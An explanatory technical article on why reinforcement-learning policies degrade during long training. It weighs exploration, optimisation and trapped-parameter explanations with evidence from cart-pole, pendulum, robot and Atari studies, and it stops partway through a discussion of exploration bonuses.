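# Why a reinforcement-learning policy gets worse during long training: exploration, optimisation or trapped parameters

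## Three reasons a policy's return can fall, and why they are hard to separate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and training adjusts this rule so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of the rewards the agent receives. A policy gets worse when its average return falls.

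During long training, a policy's return often climbs, levels off and then falls, even though the task has not changed. The fall may come from how the agent explores, from how the algorithm updates its network, or from network weights that stay trapped in one region despite further updates. Each cause needs a different fix, but the return curve rarely shows which one is responsible.

A cart that slides on a rail with a freely swinging pole attached is a convenient small example. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained controllers on a physical version of this system. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller chooses one of three motor commands, left, stop or right, 20 times a second. The reward is −0.01 on an ordinary step, rises towards zero as the pole comes upright near the middle of the rail, and is −1 if the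 cart runs into the end of the rail. Over a full episode of 400 steps, a pole that hangs straight down gives a return of −4, while the best controllers averaged about −0.001 per step, for a return of roughly −0.4.

Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, in which later rewards count for less. With the cart-pole's γ of 0.98, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 13% of its value. Most agents also act differently in training than in evaluation. The behaviour policy, which collects the training data, includes some randomness so that the agent tries actions it currently rates as worse. The evaluation policy is the learned policy that the experimenter scores, often with that randomness switched off.

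### How DQN, SAC and PPO learn

The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, learns values and derives its policy from them. A network with weights θ estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it acts at random. Every step goes into a replay buffer, which in this case held the latest million frames, and each update draws 32 stored steps from it. For each of these the algorithm computes a target

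$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta)$$

from the reward r and the next state s′, and then changes the weights to shrink the squared gap between y and Q(s, a). The target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. DQN is an off-policy method, because it learns from data that older versions of the policy collected.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses a replay buffer, but it handles continuous actions such as motor torques, where the agent cannot compare every action to find the best one. It therefore trains a separate policy network, the actor, alongside critics that estimate Q. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, $r + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are, and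 α sets the size of the bonus. The critics learn from bootstrapped targets much like DQN's, and the actor shifts probability towards actions that the critics rate highly. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because the actor would otherwise learn to favour actions whose values a critic overestimates. A later version, described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), tunes α automatically to keep entropy near a target.

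Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) keeps no long-term store. It runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, makes several passes of updates over that batch, discards it and collects another. A value network helps to estimate the advantage $\hat A_t$, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Let $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the agent collected the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising

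$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)\right],$$

with ε, here a clipping range and not a rate of random actions, at about 0.2. Suppose an action with positive advantage had probability 0.30. Raising it to 0.36 improves the objective, and raising it further brings nothing. If the updates have instead pushed this good action down to 0.15, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient still pulls the probability back up.

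Clipping is meant to let the algorithm reuse a batch several times without moving the policy far from the one that collected the data. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty on large changes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which is a bound on how far the policy may move in one update. Clipping does not strictly enforce such a bound because all states share the same weights, so an update that keeps the ratio within the clipping range in one state can push it outside that range in another.

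These algorithms all train their networks on inputs and targets that keep changing, even when the environment is fixed. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) separates these two forms of non-stationarity. The inputs change because a new policy visits different states. The targets for a given state and action change because bootstrapped estimates shift as the network learns. Researchers disagree about which form does more harm. Some have found that inactive units accumulate even when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, which suggests that the changing targets are responsible. Others argue that a network could fit new targets by changing only its last layer, whereas new inputs force it to rebuild its internal features.

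### What each explanation claims

Exploration can lower return in two ways. First, random actions can lower the score directly, even though the underlying policy is no worse. Lange and colleagues found that taking one random action in twenty regularly made controllers drop a pole they could otherwise balance for minutes. Switching off the noise reveals this immediately, without further training. The second way is slower and acts through the data. An agent that explores too little, or in the wrong places, never gathers the experience it needs. When rewards were large relative to the entropy bonus, Haarnoja and colleagues saw SAC agents learn quickly at first, become nearly deterministic and then settle on poor solutions.

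The optimisation explanation is that the data are adequate but the updates fail to turn them into a better policy. The steps may be too large, the bootstrapped targets may change faster than the network can fit them, or learning about some states may make predictions worse in others (interference). The optimiser may also use outdated information, since common optimisers such as Adam scale each step using running averages of past gradients. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) adds that the shape of the objective can itself make optimisation difficult, so noisy gradient estimates are not necessarily the main problem.

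A parameter trap is a region of weights that the agent's own updates do not move it out of, although better weights exist. Saturated units can create one. A unit with a tanh activation and an input of 5 passes back about 0.0002 of the gradient it receives, so the weights that feed it hardly move, however large the error. A different optimiser may be able to leave the same region, so this explanation overlaps with the optimisation one.

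In principle, an experimenter can tell the explanations apart by taking an agent whose return has fallen and replacing one component while keeping the others fixed. The predictions below are about return after some further training.

| Explanation | Better data only | Fresh weights only | Fresh optimiser state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration starves the learner of useful data | Return recovers | Return stays low, because the new network meets the same poor data | No change |
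| The optimiser fails on adequate data | Little or no recovery | The network relearns, then runs into the same trouble | Recovery if stale running averages were at fault, none if a setting such as the learning rate was |
| The weights sit in a parameter trap | No recovery | Return recovers on the data that had failed before | No recovery |

Replacing the agent's weights with fresh ones is more informative here than restoring a checkpoint from its best period, because a good checkpoint raises the score under every explanation. Only the agent's performance after the restore can help distinguish them. Resetting the optimiser state tests only part of the optimisation explanation, because the fault may lie in a setting that the reset doesn't change. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), a stalled PPO agent resumed learning immediately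 when its policy was allowed to move less between rounds of data collection.

Exchanging data is a less clean test than it appears in the table. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a passive network on the data stream of an active agent with the same architecture. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data had been sufficient for the active agent. A learner may therefore fail on good data because another agent's behaviour generated it, so the failure alone does not show that the optimiser or the weights are at fault.

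### The agent produces its own data

The deeper difficulty is that ordinary training holds no component fixed. An agent's policy determines the data it learns from next, whereas in supervised learning the dataset stays the same however badly the network does. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) write in the *Nature* paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that an algorithm's learning ability is "confounded with its ability to generate informative data". They conclude that demonstrations in reinforcement learning, especially negative ones, take more runs and inevitably remain less definitive than in supervised learning. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, call the same problem the exploration confounder. When an agent fails to improve, its network may have lost the ability to learn from new data, or the agent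 may never have encountered the data it needed.

On the cart-pole, the loop could start with a bad round of updates that makes the controller slightly worse at catching the pole. The pole then falls early, so new episodes contain many falls and few seconds of balancing. As those episodes fill the training data, the network gets less practice at the small corrections that balancing requires, and its estimates for those situations drift. Someone who examined the agent at this point would see a shortage of useful data and blame exploration, although the trouble began with an update. The loop can equally start with too little exploration, which yields monotonous data. The network fits the data closely, some of its units saturate, and the observer finds a parameter trap. A trapped policy also repeats the same actions, which looks like a failure to explore.

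Mnih and colleagues described a short version of this loop in 2013. If the agent currently rates moving left as best, most of its training data come from the left-hand side, and if it starts to prefer moving right, most come from the right. They warned that this feedback could leave the parameters stuck in a poor local minimum or make them diverge. They proposed a replay buffer as a remedy because it averages the training data over many past policies. The buffer only slows the loop, since it eventually overwrites old experience. PPO doesn't have this delay, because a damaged policy generates its entire next batch.

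This is why the timing of an intervention matters so much. If researchers intervene long after return has fallen, all three conditions may be present, and repairing any of them might help. They are more likely to identify the original cause if they intervene when return first stops rising.

### Plateau, slow decline and collapse

Return can fall short in several ways, which support different conclusions. In a plateau, return stops rising for a long stretch while still below a level that seems reachable. In a slow decline, later checkpoints score somewhat lower than earlier ones, but the policy still does the task most of the time. A collapse is a large and lasting fall after the policy has learned the task. Dohare and colleagues report a collapse in a simulated walking ant under constant friction. PPO's return rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant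 was failing in every episode.

A decline or collapse shows that better weights exist, because the agent once had them. With a plateau, the experimenter needs other evidence that a higher return was possible. Comparing the agent with an optimal policy does not identify the cause, because the gap between them reflects the limits of both exploration and optimisation, as Berseth (2025) points out in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* Averaging over runs can also hide the shape of individual return curves. If ten runs each collapse at a different time, the mean return falls gradually, even though no single run declined slowly.

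### What to rule out first

Some apparent declines are just noise in the evaluation scores, which arises because a small change in the weights can lead the agent through quite different states. Mnih and colleagues found average game scores so erratic that learning hardly seemed to progress. They also tracked the network's average predicted value, which rose far more smoothly. However, predicted value cannot show whether a policy has declined, because it is the network's own estimate and can rise while return falls.

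Noise is more misleading when the experimenter picks out the peak afterwards. If a policy's true return never changes and it is scored 100 times with normally distributed error, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true return on average, and the scores after it will look like a decline. In one cart-pole run, the controller from episode 74 had the lowest cost in its single evaluation and brought the pole upright in 59 steps. Over five longer tests it needed 70 steps on average, and Lange and colleagues judged the controller from episode 134 to be the best. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of evaluations and scoring it on another.

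The training reward may also stop tracking the goal. Mnih and colleagues trained on rewards clipped to +1, 0 or −1 but evaluated on the real game score, so an agent could in principle collect more small rewards in training while missing the large ones that decide the score. SAC's objective includes entropy, but its published curves show only reward. In either case, the plotted return can fall while an optimiser that works perfectly increases its objective.

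Lastly, the environment may have changed unintentionally. In all five cart-pole runs, the evaluation cost rose slowly between about episode 120 and episode 200. Lange and colleagues traced this to the starting state. Each evaluation began wherever the previous training episode had left the cart, after a pause for the network update. The update took longer as data accumulated, so the pole lost more of its leftover swing before the evaluation began. The controller then had to supply more energy. By around episode 200 the pole had practically no swing left to lose, yet all five runs later got noticeably worse.

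## A cart-pole controller that unlearned: switching exploration off

In the cart-pole study, Lange and colleagues scored the policy after each training episode by running one evaluation episode with exploration switched off (ε = 0), then discarded the evaluation data. Random actions therefore cannot have lowered these scores directly, but exploration could still have caused the decline after episode 200 through its effect on the training data.

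### The training loop and the decline

The algorithm, NFQ2.0, is a modern version of neural fitted Q-iteration, a 2005 forerunner of DQN. Unlike DQN, it separates data collection from learning. The controller runs an episode of up to 400 steps and adds every step to the dataset. The algorithm then computes a target for each stored step and trains the network for eight passes over the dataset with those targets fixed. It completes four such rounds before the next episode. It trains the same network throughout and never discards data, so the dataset holds up to 200,000 steps by episode 500.

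The rate of random actions falls from 0.8 to 0.05 over the first quarter of the run and then stays there. It had been constant for about 75 episodes when performance began to decline, so the decline did not coincide with a change in that rate. But the number of gradient updates after each episode kept growing with the dataset. With batches of 2,048, these settings imply roughly 600 updates after episode 100 and 3,100 after episode 500, which raises the replay ratio from about 1.6 to about 8.

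Between episodes 100 and 200, the vast majority of policies brought the pole upright and kept it within 10 degrees of vertical until the evaluation ended. After that, most policies regularly let the pole leave this band, dropped it, or let the cart drift away from the middle of the rail. A few evaluations went much worse than those before and after them, because the pole never came up or the cart hit the end of the rail. Most of these had started with the cart close to the end, and the same policies performed normally from random starting positions. Lange and colleagues attributed these failures to unlucky starts. They likened the wider decline to overfitting and left finding its cause to future work.

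### Changing the noise and freezing the data

To test the effect of exploration, Lange and colleagues trained controllers with the exploration rate ε fixed at 0.1 and at 0. They measured stability as the pole's average deviation from vertical once it had settled. At ε = 0.1 the best policy deviated by 1.49 degrees, within the range of 1.25 to 1.69 for the best policies of the five standard runs. At ε = 0 the best policy deviated by 0.80 degrees, and eight others stayed below 1 degree. That run also seemed to avoid the decline a little longer. However, they report only one result for each rate and say the advantage may be luck.

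Every evaluation was free of noise, so ε could affect these scores only through the data. The result at ε = 0 fits poorly with the idea that the controller declined because it no longer experienced failures. Without random actions it should have had the fewest accidental falls to learn from, yet it balanced best. This doesn't show that exploration is unnecessary in general, because the reward in these runs improved gradually as the pole came up, which guided the controller towards the goal. When Lange and colleagues removed that guidance and kept the usual random actions, one run in five never found the upright position in 300 episodes.

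The offline runs are more informative because they involve no new data. Lange and colleagues took the first 134 episodes of one run and trained three new networks on them from scratch, at a tenth of the original learning rate. All three produced good policies after 64 to 80 rounds of targets, but two of them visibly deteriorated within 400 rounds. The dataset did not change, so neither exploration nor a shift in the data can explain this. This is the study's best evidence against a purely exploratory account of the decline, although it comes from only three runs, and the only link to the online decline is that the curves look similar. The offline decline could have a cause of its own, because offline training never tries the actions the network overrates and so never collects the data that would correct those estimates.

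In a further run, a new network learned offline from all 500 episodes of a standard run, including the 300 recorded after the decline began. Over five long tests, its most stable policy deviated by 1.19 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best policy from online training, which came from a different run, deviated by 1.24 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.06. These results are practically equal, so the full dataset still contained enough information to learn a good controller, and a shortage of useful data can't be the whole explanation for the decline.

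Recovery with fresh weights on the same data is what we would expect if the old parameters were trapped. But this run also used the lower learning rate, and at the original rate offline training was less stable and gave worse policies. Larger batches also helped. The problem may therefore have been the optimiser's settings, and gentler updates might have repaired the old weights.

Two online runs bear on that choice. In one, Lange and colleagues lowered the learning rate tenfold for 500 episodes. The decline was weaker or came later, and some of the steadiest policies appeared at episodes 390, 426 and 498. In the other, they trained a fresh network after every episode, so that no weights carried over. About half of the later policies still failed to keep the pole up reliably. Performance can therefore be unstable without old weights, though this run also computed targets only once per episode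 instead of four times. Together, the comparisons favour the optimisation explanation, but most rest on one run each.

### How noise lowers the score of an unchanged policy

Many experimenters read performance from training episodes, where the noise is still on. Suppose an agent takes a random action on 5% of steps, and 2% of those random actions are fatal. The chance of a fatal action at any step is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the chance of surviving T steps is

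$$P(T) = (1 - 0.001)^T.$$

With fixed exploration noise, the policy completes a 200-step episode with probability 0.82 and a 1,000-step episode with probability 0.37. It would never fail without the noise. If an experimenter raises the time limit from 200 to 1,000 steps, the share of completed episodes therefore falls by more than half without any change in the weights.

The same arithmetic can produce a false plateau. With no time limit, this agent survives 1,000 steps on average no matter how good its policy becomes, so the training curve levels off even if the policy keeps improving.

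On the physical cart-pole, the controller can swing the pole up again after dropping it. But the swing-up accounts for most of a good controller's loss, so a single drop would roughly double that loss, lowering the return from about −0.4 to about −0.8.

### A successful controller stops visiting failures

Exploration also affects a policy through the training data, and this effect remains after the noise is switched off. As a controller improves, the pole falls less often. In a buffer of fixed size, new successes overwrite old failures, and the network trains almost entirely on states where the pole is near upright. These updates can interfere with its estimates for other states and make them less accurate. When a disturbance later tips the pole, the controller relies on estimates that training has not corrected for a long time.

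In *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018) examined how the buffer's contents affect learning on two simulated control tasks. One task was to swing up and balance a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The other was to position a steel ball on a track using four electromagnets. Their agent used DDPG, an actor-critic method like SAC but with a deterministic policy, so they added noise to its actions. They reduced this noise to 10% of its initial size by episode 500. The standard buffer held the last 50 episodes, and they ran each condition 50 times.

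At episode 100 of one pendulum run, after thorough early exploration, the policy could swing the pendulum up in either direction, though it favoured one. Over the next 300 episodes, the noise shrank and the buffer filled with swings in the favoured direction. By episode 390, the updates had erased the policy's ability to swing the pendulum up the other way. The preferred direction then changed several times, which took the agent into states its critic had not recently been trained on. By episode 507, the policy could no longer balance the pendulum.

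To test whether a lack of variety was responsible, de Bruin and colleagues replaced a fraction of the stored steps with synthetic ones, drawing a state or an action at random and using the simulator to compute the outcome. The learning algorithm stayed the same. On the pendulum, performance late in training became far more stable, especially with small buffers. A buffer that kept a random sample of all past experience worked as well as one that kept everything. The experiment shows that narrow data can cause a decline, but because these agents had varied data throughout, it doesn't show whether better data would rescue a policy that has already got worse.

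More variety did not help on the magnet task, where random states made performance worse. The magnetic force varies sharply with position, and de Bruin and colleagues suggest that the networks needed to be most accurate in the states the policy visits. The same group had earlier proposed, in *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Through Distribution-based Experience Retention* (2016), training on data whose distribution lies between the policy's own and a uniform one.

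The algorithm also mattered. When de Bruin and colleagues trained DQN on the pendulum, more uniform data seemed to hurt it. DQN needs only the best action in each state to have the highest value, so precise estimates for every action may waste capacity. NFQ2.0 is much more like DQN than DDPG, so the DDPG result on the pendulum is a weak guide to the cart-pole. NFQ2.0 also never deleted any data, though the influence of the early episodes may have faded. The first 100 episodes, which included the early failures, made up half the data at episode 200 and still a fifth at episode 500.

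More exploration does not reliably fix the problem either. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) reports cart-pole experiments in which standard agents with too small a replay buffer never became stable, as the narrowing account would predict. But agents whose ε could not fall below a set minimum also failed to become stable, at every minimum tried.

### Scoring the same checkpoint with noise on and off

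To separate the direct effect of noise from a real decline in the policy, an experimenter can save one checkpoint from the best period and one from after the fall, then score both with training stopped. Each checkpoint runs many episodes with the noise off and many with it on, using the same set of starting states and the same time limit. The noisy runs must use the same noise level for both checkpoints, even if that level changed during training. The starting states should vary because a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator repeats the same episode whenever it starts from the same state. Noise-free scores in Atari-style games have the same problem.

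If the later checkpoint scores lower with the noise off, the policy itself has become worse. If it scores lower only with the noise on, the policy has become less robust to disturbances. If neither score differs, the apparent decline came from something else, such as a change in the noise level or the episode length. Exploration could still have caused a drop in the noise-free score, because poor data may have damaged the policy earlier in training.

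Each condition needs about 150 episodes for a gap between 80% and 70% success to equal two standard errors. On the physical cart-pole, that takes 50 minutes per condition. Short tests can also miss rare failures. The controller from episode 105 looked sound in its single 20-second evaluation, but in longer tests Lange and colleagues saw it drop the pole several times after balancing for a while.

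In a September 2026 robot study, *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu scored one set of weights four times, running 210 episodes each time and changing only the random seed. The success rates ranged from 0.548 to 0.629, with a standard deviation of 0.0375. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.034 if the episodes were independent. With this much variation, two evaluations of the same policy can easily differ by five percentage points, and occasionally by ten.

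The variation also depended on the checkpoint. Another set of weights gave a standard deviation of 0.0147 over four evaluations. On a different machine, the standard deviation over three evaluations was 0.0198 for the healthy starting policy and up to 0.0676 for a degraded one. These estimates are rough because they come from few repeats, but they suggest that a declining policy may need more test episodes than a healthy one. The same starting weights succeeded in 136 of 210 episodes on one machine and 121 on the other, so scores from different machines should not appear on the same curve.

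### Three noise rules for a robot policy

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu also compared ways of exploring during training. Their policy has 450 million parameters and turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. After it had learned by imitating demonstrations, they trained it further with PPO on seven simulated tasks at once. The policy forms each action by refining random numbers over ten steps, and exploration adds more noise at every step. They fixed the size of this noise, trained a small network to set it, or used a controller to adjust it. The controller lowers the noise in familiar situations where success is predicted and raises it where the critics' predicted returns are low or differ from each other.

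The table shows average success over the last five evaluations. The starting policy scored 0.648. A task counts as lost if its success rate fell below half its starting value.

| Exploration noise in training | Success rate in each run | Tasks lost out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 0.316, 0.472, 0.510 | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned by a network | 0.317, 0.169, 0.262 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Adjusted by the controller | 0.585, 0.564, 0.589 | 0, 0, 0 |
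| Fixed at 0.18 | 0.496 | 1 |
| Fixed at 0.15 | 0.559, 0.463 | 0, 2 |

All these scores come from evaluations at the same noise level, 0.25, so differences between the rows reflect training rather than the amount of noise in the test. The study never scored a policy with the noise off, so it cannot show how much of the damage would remain without it.

Lower average noise does not readily explain the controller's advantage, because its average was between 0.235 and 0.244 in the two main runs with usable logs, close to the fixed 0.25. The controller used more noise on tasks that had started with low success and less on those that had started with high success. This fits the idea that the noise affected learning by changing the training data. PPO has no replay buffer, so a task that the policy stops completing also stops supplying rewards to learn from, much as a language model's answers become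 less varied when its policy entropy falls. Some lost tasks did recover, though, so low success was not always permanent.

The evidence is thin, with only three runs per rule. Comparing fixed noise with the controller on whether a run lost any task gives p = 0.40. With so few runs, p could not fall below 0.10 even if every run under one rule lost a task and no run under the other did. No rule improved on the starting policy. On eight other tasks with smaller policies, the controller and fixed noise differed clearly only twice, and fixed noise did better both times.

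A pilot in the same study suggests that the size of the updates also mattered. The main runs stored weights in a 16-bit format, which can round small updates away. When Yardımcı and Çoğurcu kept a more precise copy so that small updates could accumulate, the fixed-noise policy's success fell from 0.316 to 0.086 and it lost all seven tasks. The controller's policy fell from 0.585 to 0.283 and lost three. The same exploration rules did far more damage once the weights moved further, but each result comes from a single run and the code versions were not identical.

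## Comparing the learned policy with the best episodes it produced

Scoring a checkpoint with the noise off shows whether the policy itself has become worse, but not whether the training data still contained anything better to learn from. Berseth proposed a way to check this that needs little extra computation, which is to compare the policy's usual return with that of the agent's best episodes. If the policy usually scores far below them, Berseth infers that the agent found good behaviour but its updates failed to make it routine, so optimisation is the problem. If the policy scores about as well as its best episodes, it has little left to learn from the existing data, and the agent needs to explore better.

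The check requires no extra training, only an environment wrapper that records every reward and the end of every episode. However, luck can also produce a large gap, and after the policy gets worse, the most obvious measure of the gap grows whatever the cause.

### Three definitions of the best experience

The first definition is the single episode with the highest return in the whole run. Berseth treats its list of actions as a policy in its own right, one that ignores what it observes and simply replays the list:

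$$\hat\pi^* = \arg\max_{(a_0,\dots,a_T)\in D_\infty}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $D_\infty$ is all the experience the agent has collected.

The second definition is the average return of the top 5% of all episodes. If the agent has completed n episodes and $R_{(i)}$ is the i-th highest return, then

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{(i)}, \qquad k = \frac{n}{20}.$$

After 10,000 episodes, this is the average of the best 500. The third definition applies the same formula only to recent episodes, those in the replay buffer. Berseth considers this version fairer because an agent may no longer have access to the best episodes of its lifetime. PPO has no replay buffer, so the recording code has to keep a window of recent episodes for it.

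To compare algorithms across a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$, Berseth divides each gap by the distance between the best experience and the starting policy $\pi_0$, then averages:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{T}} \frac{\hat V_m - V_m^{\pi}}{\hat V_m - V_m^{\pi_0}}.$$

Suppose the starting policy scores 10, the best experience averages 110 and the learned policy averages 40. The normalised gap is then (110 − 40)/(110 − 10), or 0.7. A gap of 0 means the learned policy matches its best experience, and a gap of 1 means it scores the same as the starting policy.

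Berseth illustrates the idea with two algorithms that have the same average return. Algorithm A generates much better episodes than its policy usually achieves, while B has already learned what it can from its data. Berseth prefers B, arguing that it would overtake A if it had A's experience. This is doubtful because networks often fail to learn from data another agent collected.

### What the gaps looked like

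Berseth trained PPO and DQN with four random seeds on several kinds of task, including simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, full Atari games, the simplified Atari games in MinAtar, and the survival game Craftax. Overall, the best episodes were two to three times as good as the learned policy's average.

The gap between the learned policy and its best episodes was almost zero on HalfCheetah, a running robot that common algorithms now handle easily. It was large on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must avoid traps and find keys to earn any reward. The learned policy scored close to zero in that game, while the top 5% of episodes scored far more. (Berseth attributes this run to DQN in the text but to PPO in the figure caption.) On Atari-5, a set of five games chosen to represent the full collection, the normalised gap was about 0.68. The gap was similar whether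 the best episodes came from all of training or only from recent experience, so some of the better episodes were recent.

DQN scored higher than PPO on these games, but PPO had a smaller gap between its learned policy and its recent experience. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN. In many tasks the gap did not shrink with further training, which Berseth takes as a sign that more data and updates would not be enough to close it.

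The Montezuma's Revenge result has some independent support. Burda, Edwards and colleagues note in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that even random actions find the first key every few hundred thousand steps, so poor scores do not necessarily mean that exploration failed. Learning about one part of the game may also damage predictions in another. But their PPO agent, without any exploration bonus, reached an average score of 2,497 after about 2 billion frames. PPO is therefore not limited to scores near zero, and the gap in Berseth's runs could be partly due to the length or settings of training.

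In MinAtar Breakout, DQN's policy came close to the lifetime top 5% when its random actions were removed. Much of the original gap therefore came from exploration noise, which pushed the agent off good paths it had already learned. PPO, however, did poorly on HalfCheetah and Montezuma's Revenge when it always took its preferred action. Berseth suggests that on HalfCheetah it soon reached states it had rarely seen in training. Experimenters who use this method should report the gap with the noise on and off, because a gap that disappears without noise needs no change to the optimiser.

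### How much of the gap is luck?

Selecting the best 5% of episodes selects for luck as well as skill. Suppose a policy never changes and its returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The cut-off for the top 5% is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and the average above that cut-off is

$$100 + 20 \times \frac{\varphi(1.645)}{0.05} \approx 100 + 20 \times 2.06 \approx 141,$$

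where φ is the standard normal density. The policy therefore falls 41 points short of its "best experience" although nothing is wrong with its optimisation. The best single episode is even more biased, and it gets worse as the run gets longer. It would be about 165 after 1,000 episodes and 177 after 10,000.

A ratio of 1.41 is well below the two to three that Berseth found. But game scores are often skewed, with many poor episodes and a few excellent ones. If returns followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the top 5% would average about 400. Assuming the starting policy scored zero, the normalised gap would be 0.75, which is larger than the 0.68 on Atari-5. The gap can be even larger when rewards are sparse. A policy that scores 400 in one episode out of 20 and nothing in the rest averages 20, but its top 5% average 400. Chance could therefore produce gaps as large as Berseth's.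 Whether it did depends on how widely each policy's returns were spread.

An experimenter can estimate this part directly by freezing the current weights, running perhaps 1,000 new episodes with the usual noise, and taking the top 5%. In the first example, these would also score about 141, leaving no unexplained gap. If the top 5% of recent training episodes scored clearly higher than the frozen policy's top 5%, slightly different, recent versions of the policy really were better. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends a similar independent re-test for the best score in a training run.

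Even when optimisation is working, there can be a gap that reflects real ability. Suppose a language model solves a problem with probability 0.3 on each attempt. With eight independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) treats the difference between these two success rates as room for training to turn occasional successes into regular ones. On that reading, a large gap early in training is a good sign, and it suggests a fault only if it persists as training continues.

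### When replaying the episode settles the question

Deterministic games address the objection about luck. If a game always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same result, the best episode can be repeated exactly. Berseth used a deterministic version of MinAtar Space Invaders to compare DQN's best recorded action sequence with the learned policy, run without exploration noise. The learned policy scored much lower. Selection bias cannot explain the difference, because the agent could have obtained its best score again.

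The result proves that the agent had encountered better behaviour, but not that it should have learned a general policy that good, because an action sequence can succeed without being robust. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for good action sequences, remembers them and repeats the best one. The researchers tested it on ordinary Atari games and again with "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one.

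| Space Invaders, average score | Deterministic | With sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| The Brute | 1,432 | 148 |
| DQN | 673 | 687 |

Compared with the Brute's memorised sequence, DQN seems to miss half of the available score. Adding a little randomness makes the sequence nearly worthless but leaves DQN's policy as good as before. The experimenter may want a learner to give up some of the score for a policy that copes with disturbances.

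Most of the environments Berseth used are not deterministic. The standard games in *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) have sticky actions with probability 0.1 and place some objects at random, which is why Berseth needed a modified version. HalfCheetah was also non-deterministic, and Berseth found that the single-episode measure estimated the best performance poorly there. Craftax varies even more, because it generates a new world for every episode and reshuffles the effects of its potions (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). An excellent episode may have taken place in an easy world, and its actions would be of little use in the next one.

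In such environments, copying the best episodes can be a mistake. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions, one that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose on average. Among the episodes that paid exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used a gamble with an average payoff of −2.5. A policy that imitates those episodes earns $\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$ on average. More data does not help, because selecting episodes by outcome removes the ones in which the same gamble lost.

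### Exploration bonuses and larger networks

If better exploration produces better episodes and the policy improves as much, the gap between them should stay about the same. Berseth tested this by adding random network distillation (RND), a method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the observations the agent has collected. The prediction error is large in states unlike those seen before and shrinks as those states become familiar. The agent receives this error as a bonus $i_t$ on top of the game's reward $e_t$, so it maximises $e_t + i_t$.

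With RND, the average return of both PPO and DQN rose, but so did the gap between that average and the return of their best episodes. Berseth plots this for PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders and Craftax, and concludes that the extra exploration produced good episodes faster than the agents could learn from them.

There are at least two other explanations. The first is that the plots show the gap in points, which grows when scores grow. If every return doubles, a policy with a mean of 100 and a top 5% average of 141 moves to 200 and 282. The gap doubles from 41 to 82, even though the mean is still the same fraction of the top 5% average. The normalised gap would avoid this problem.

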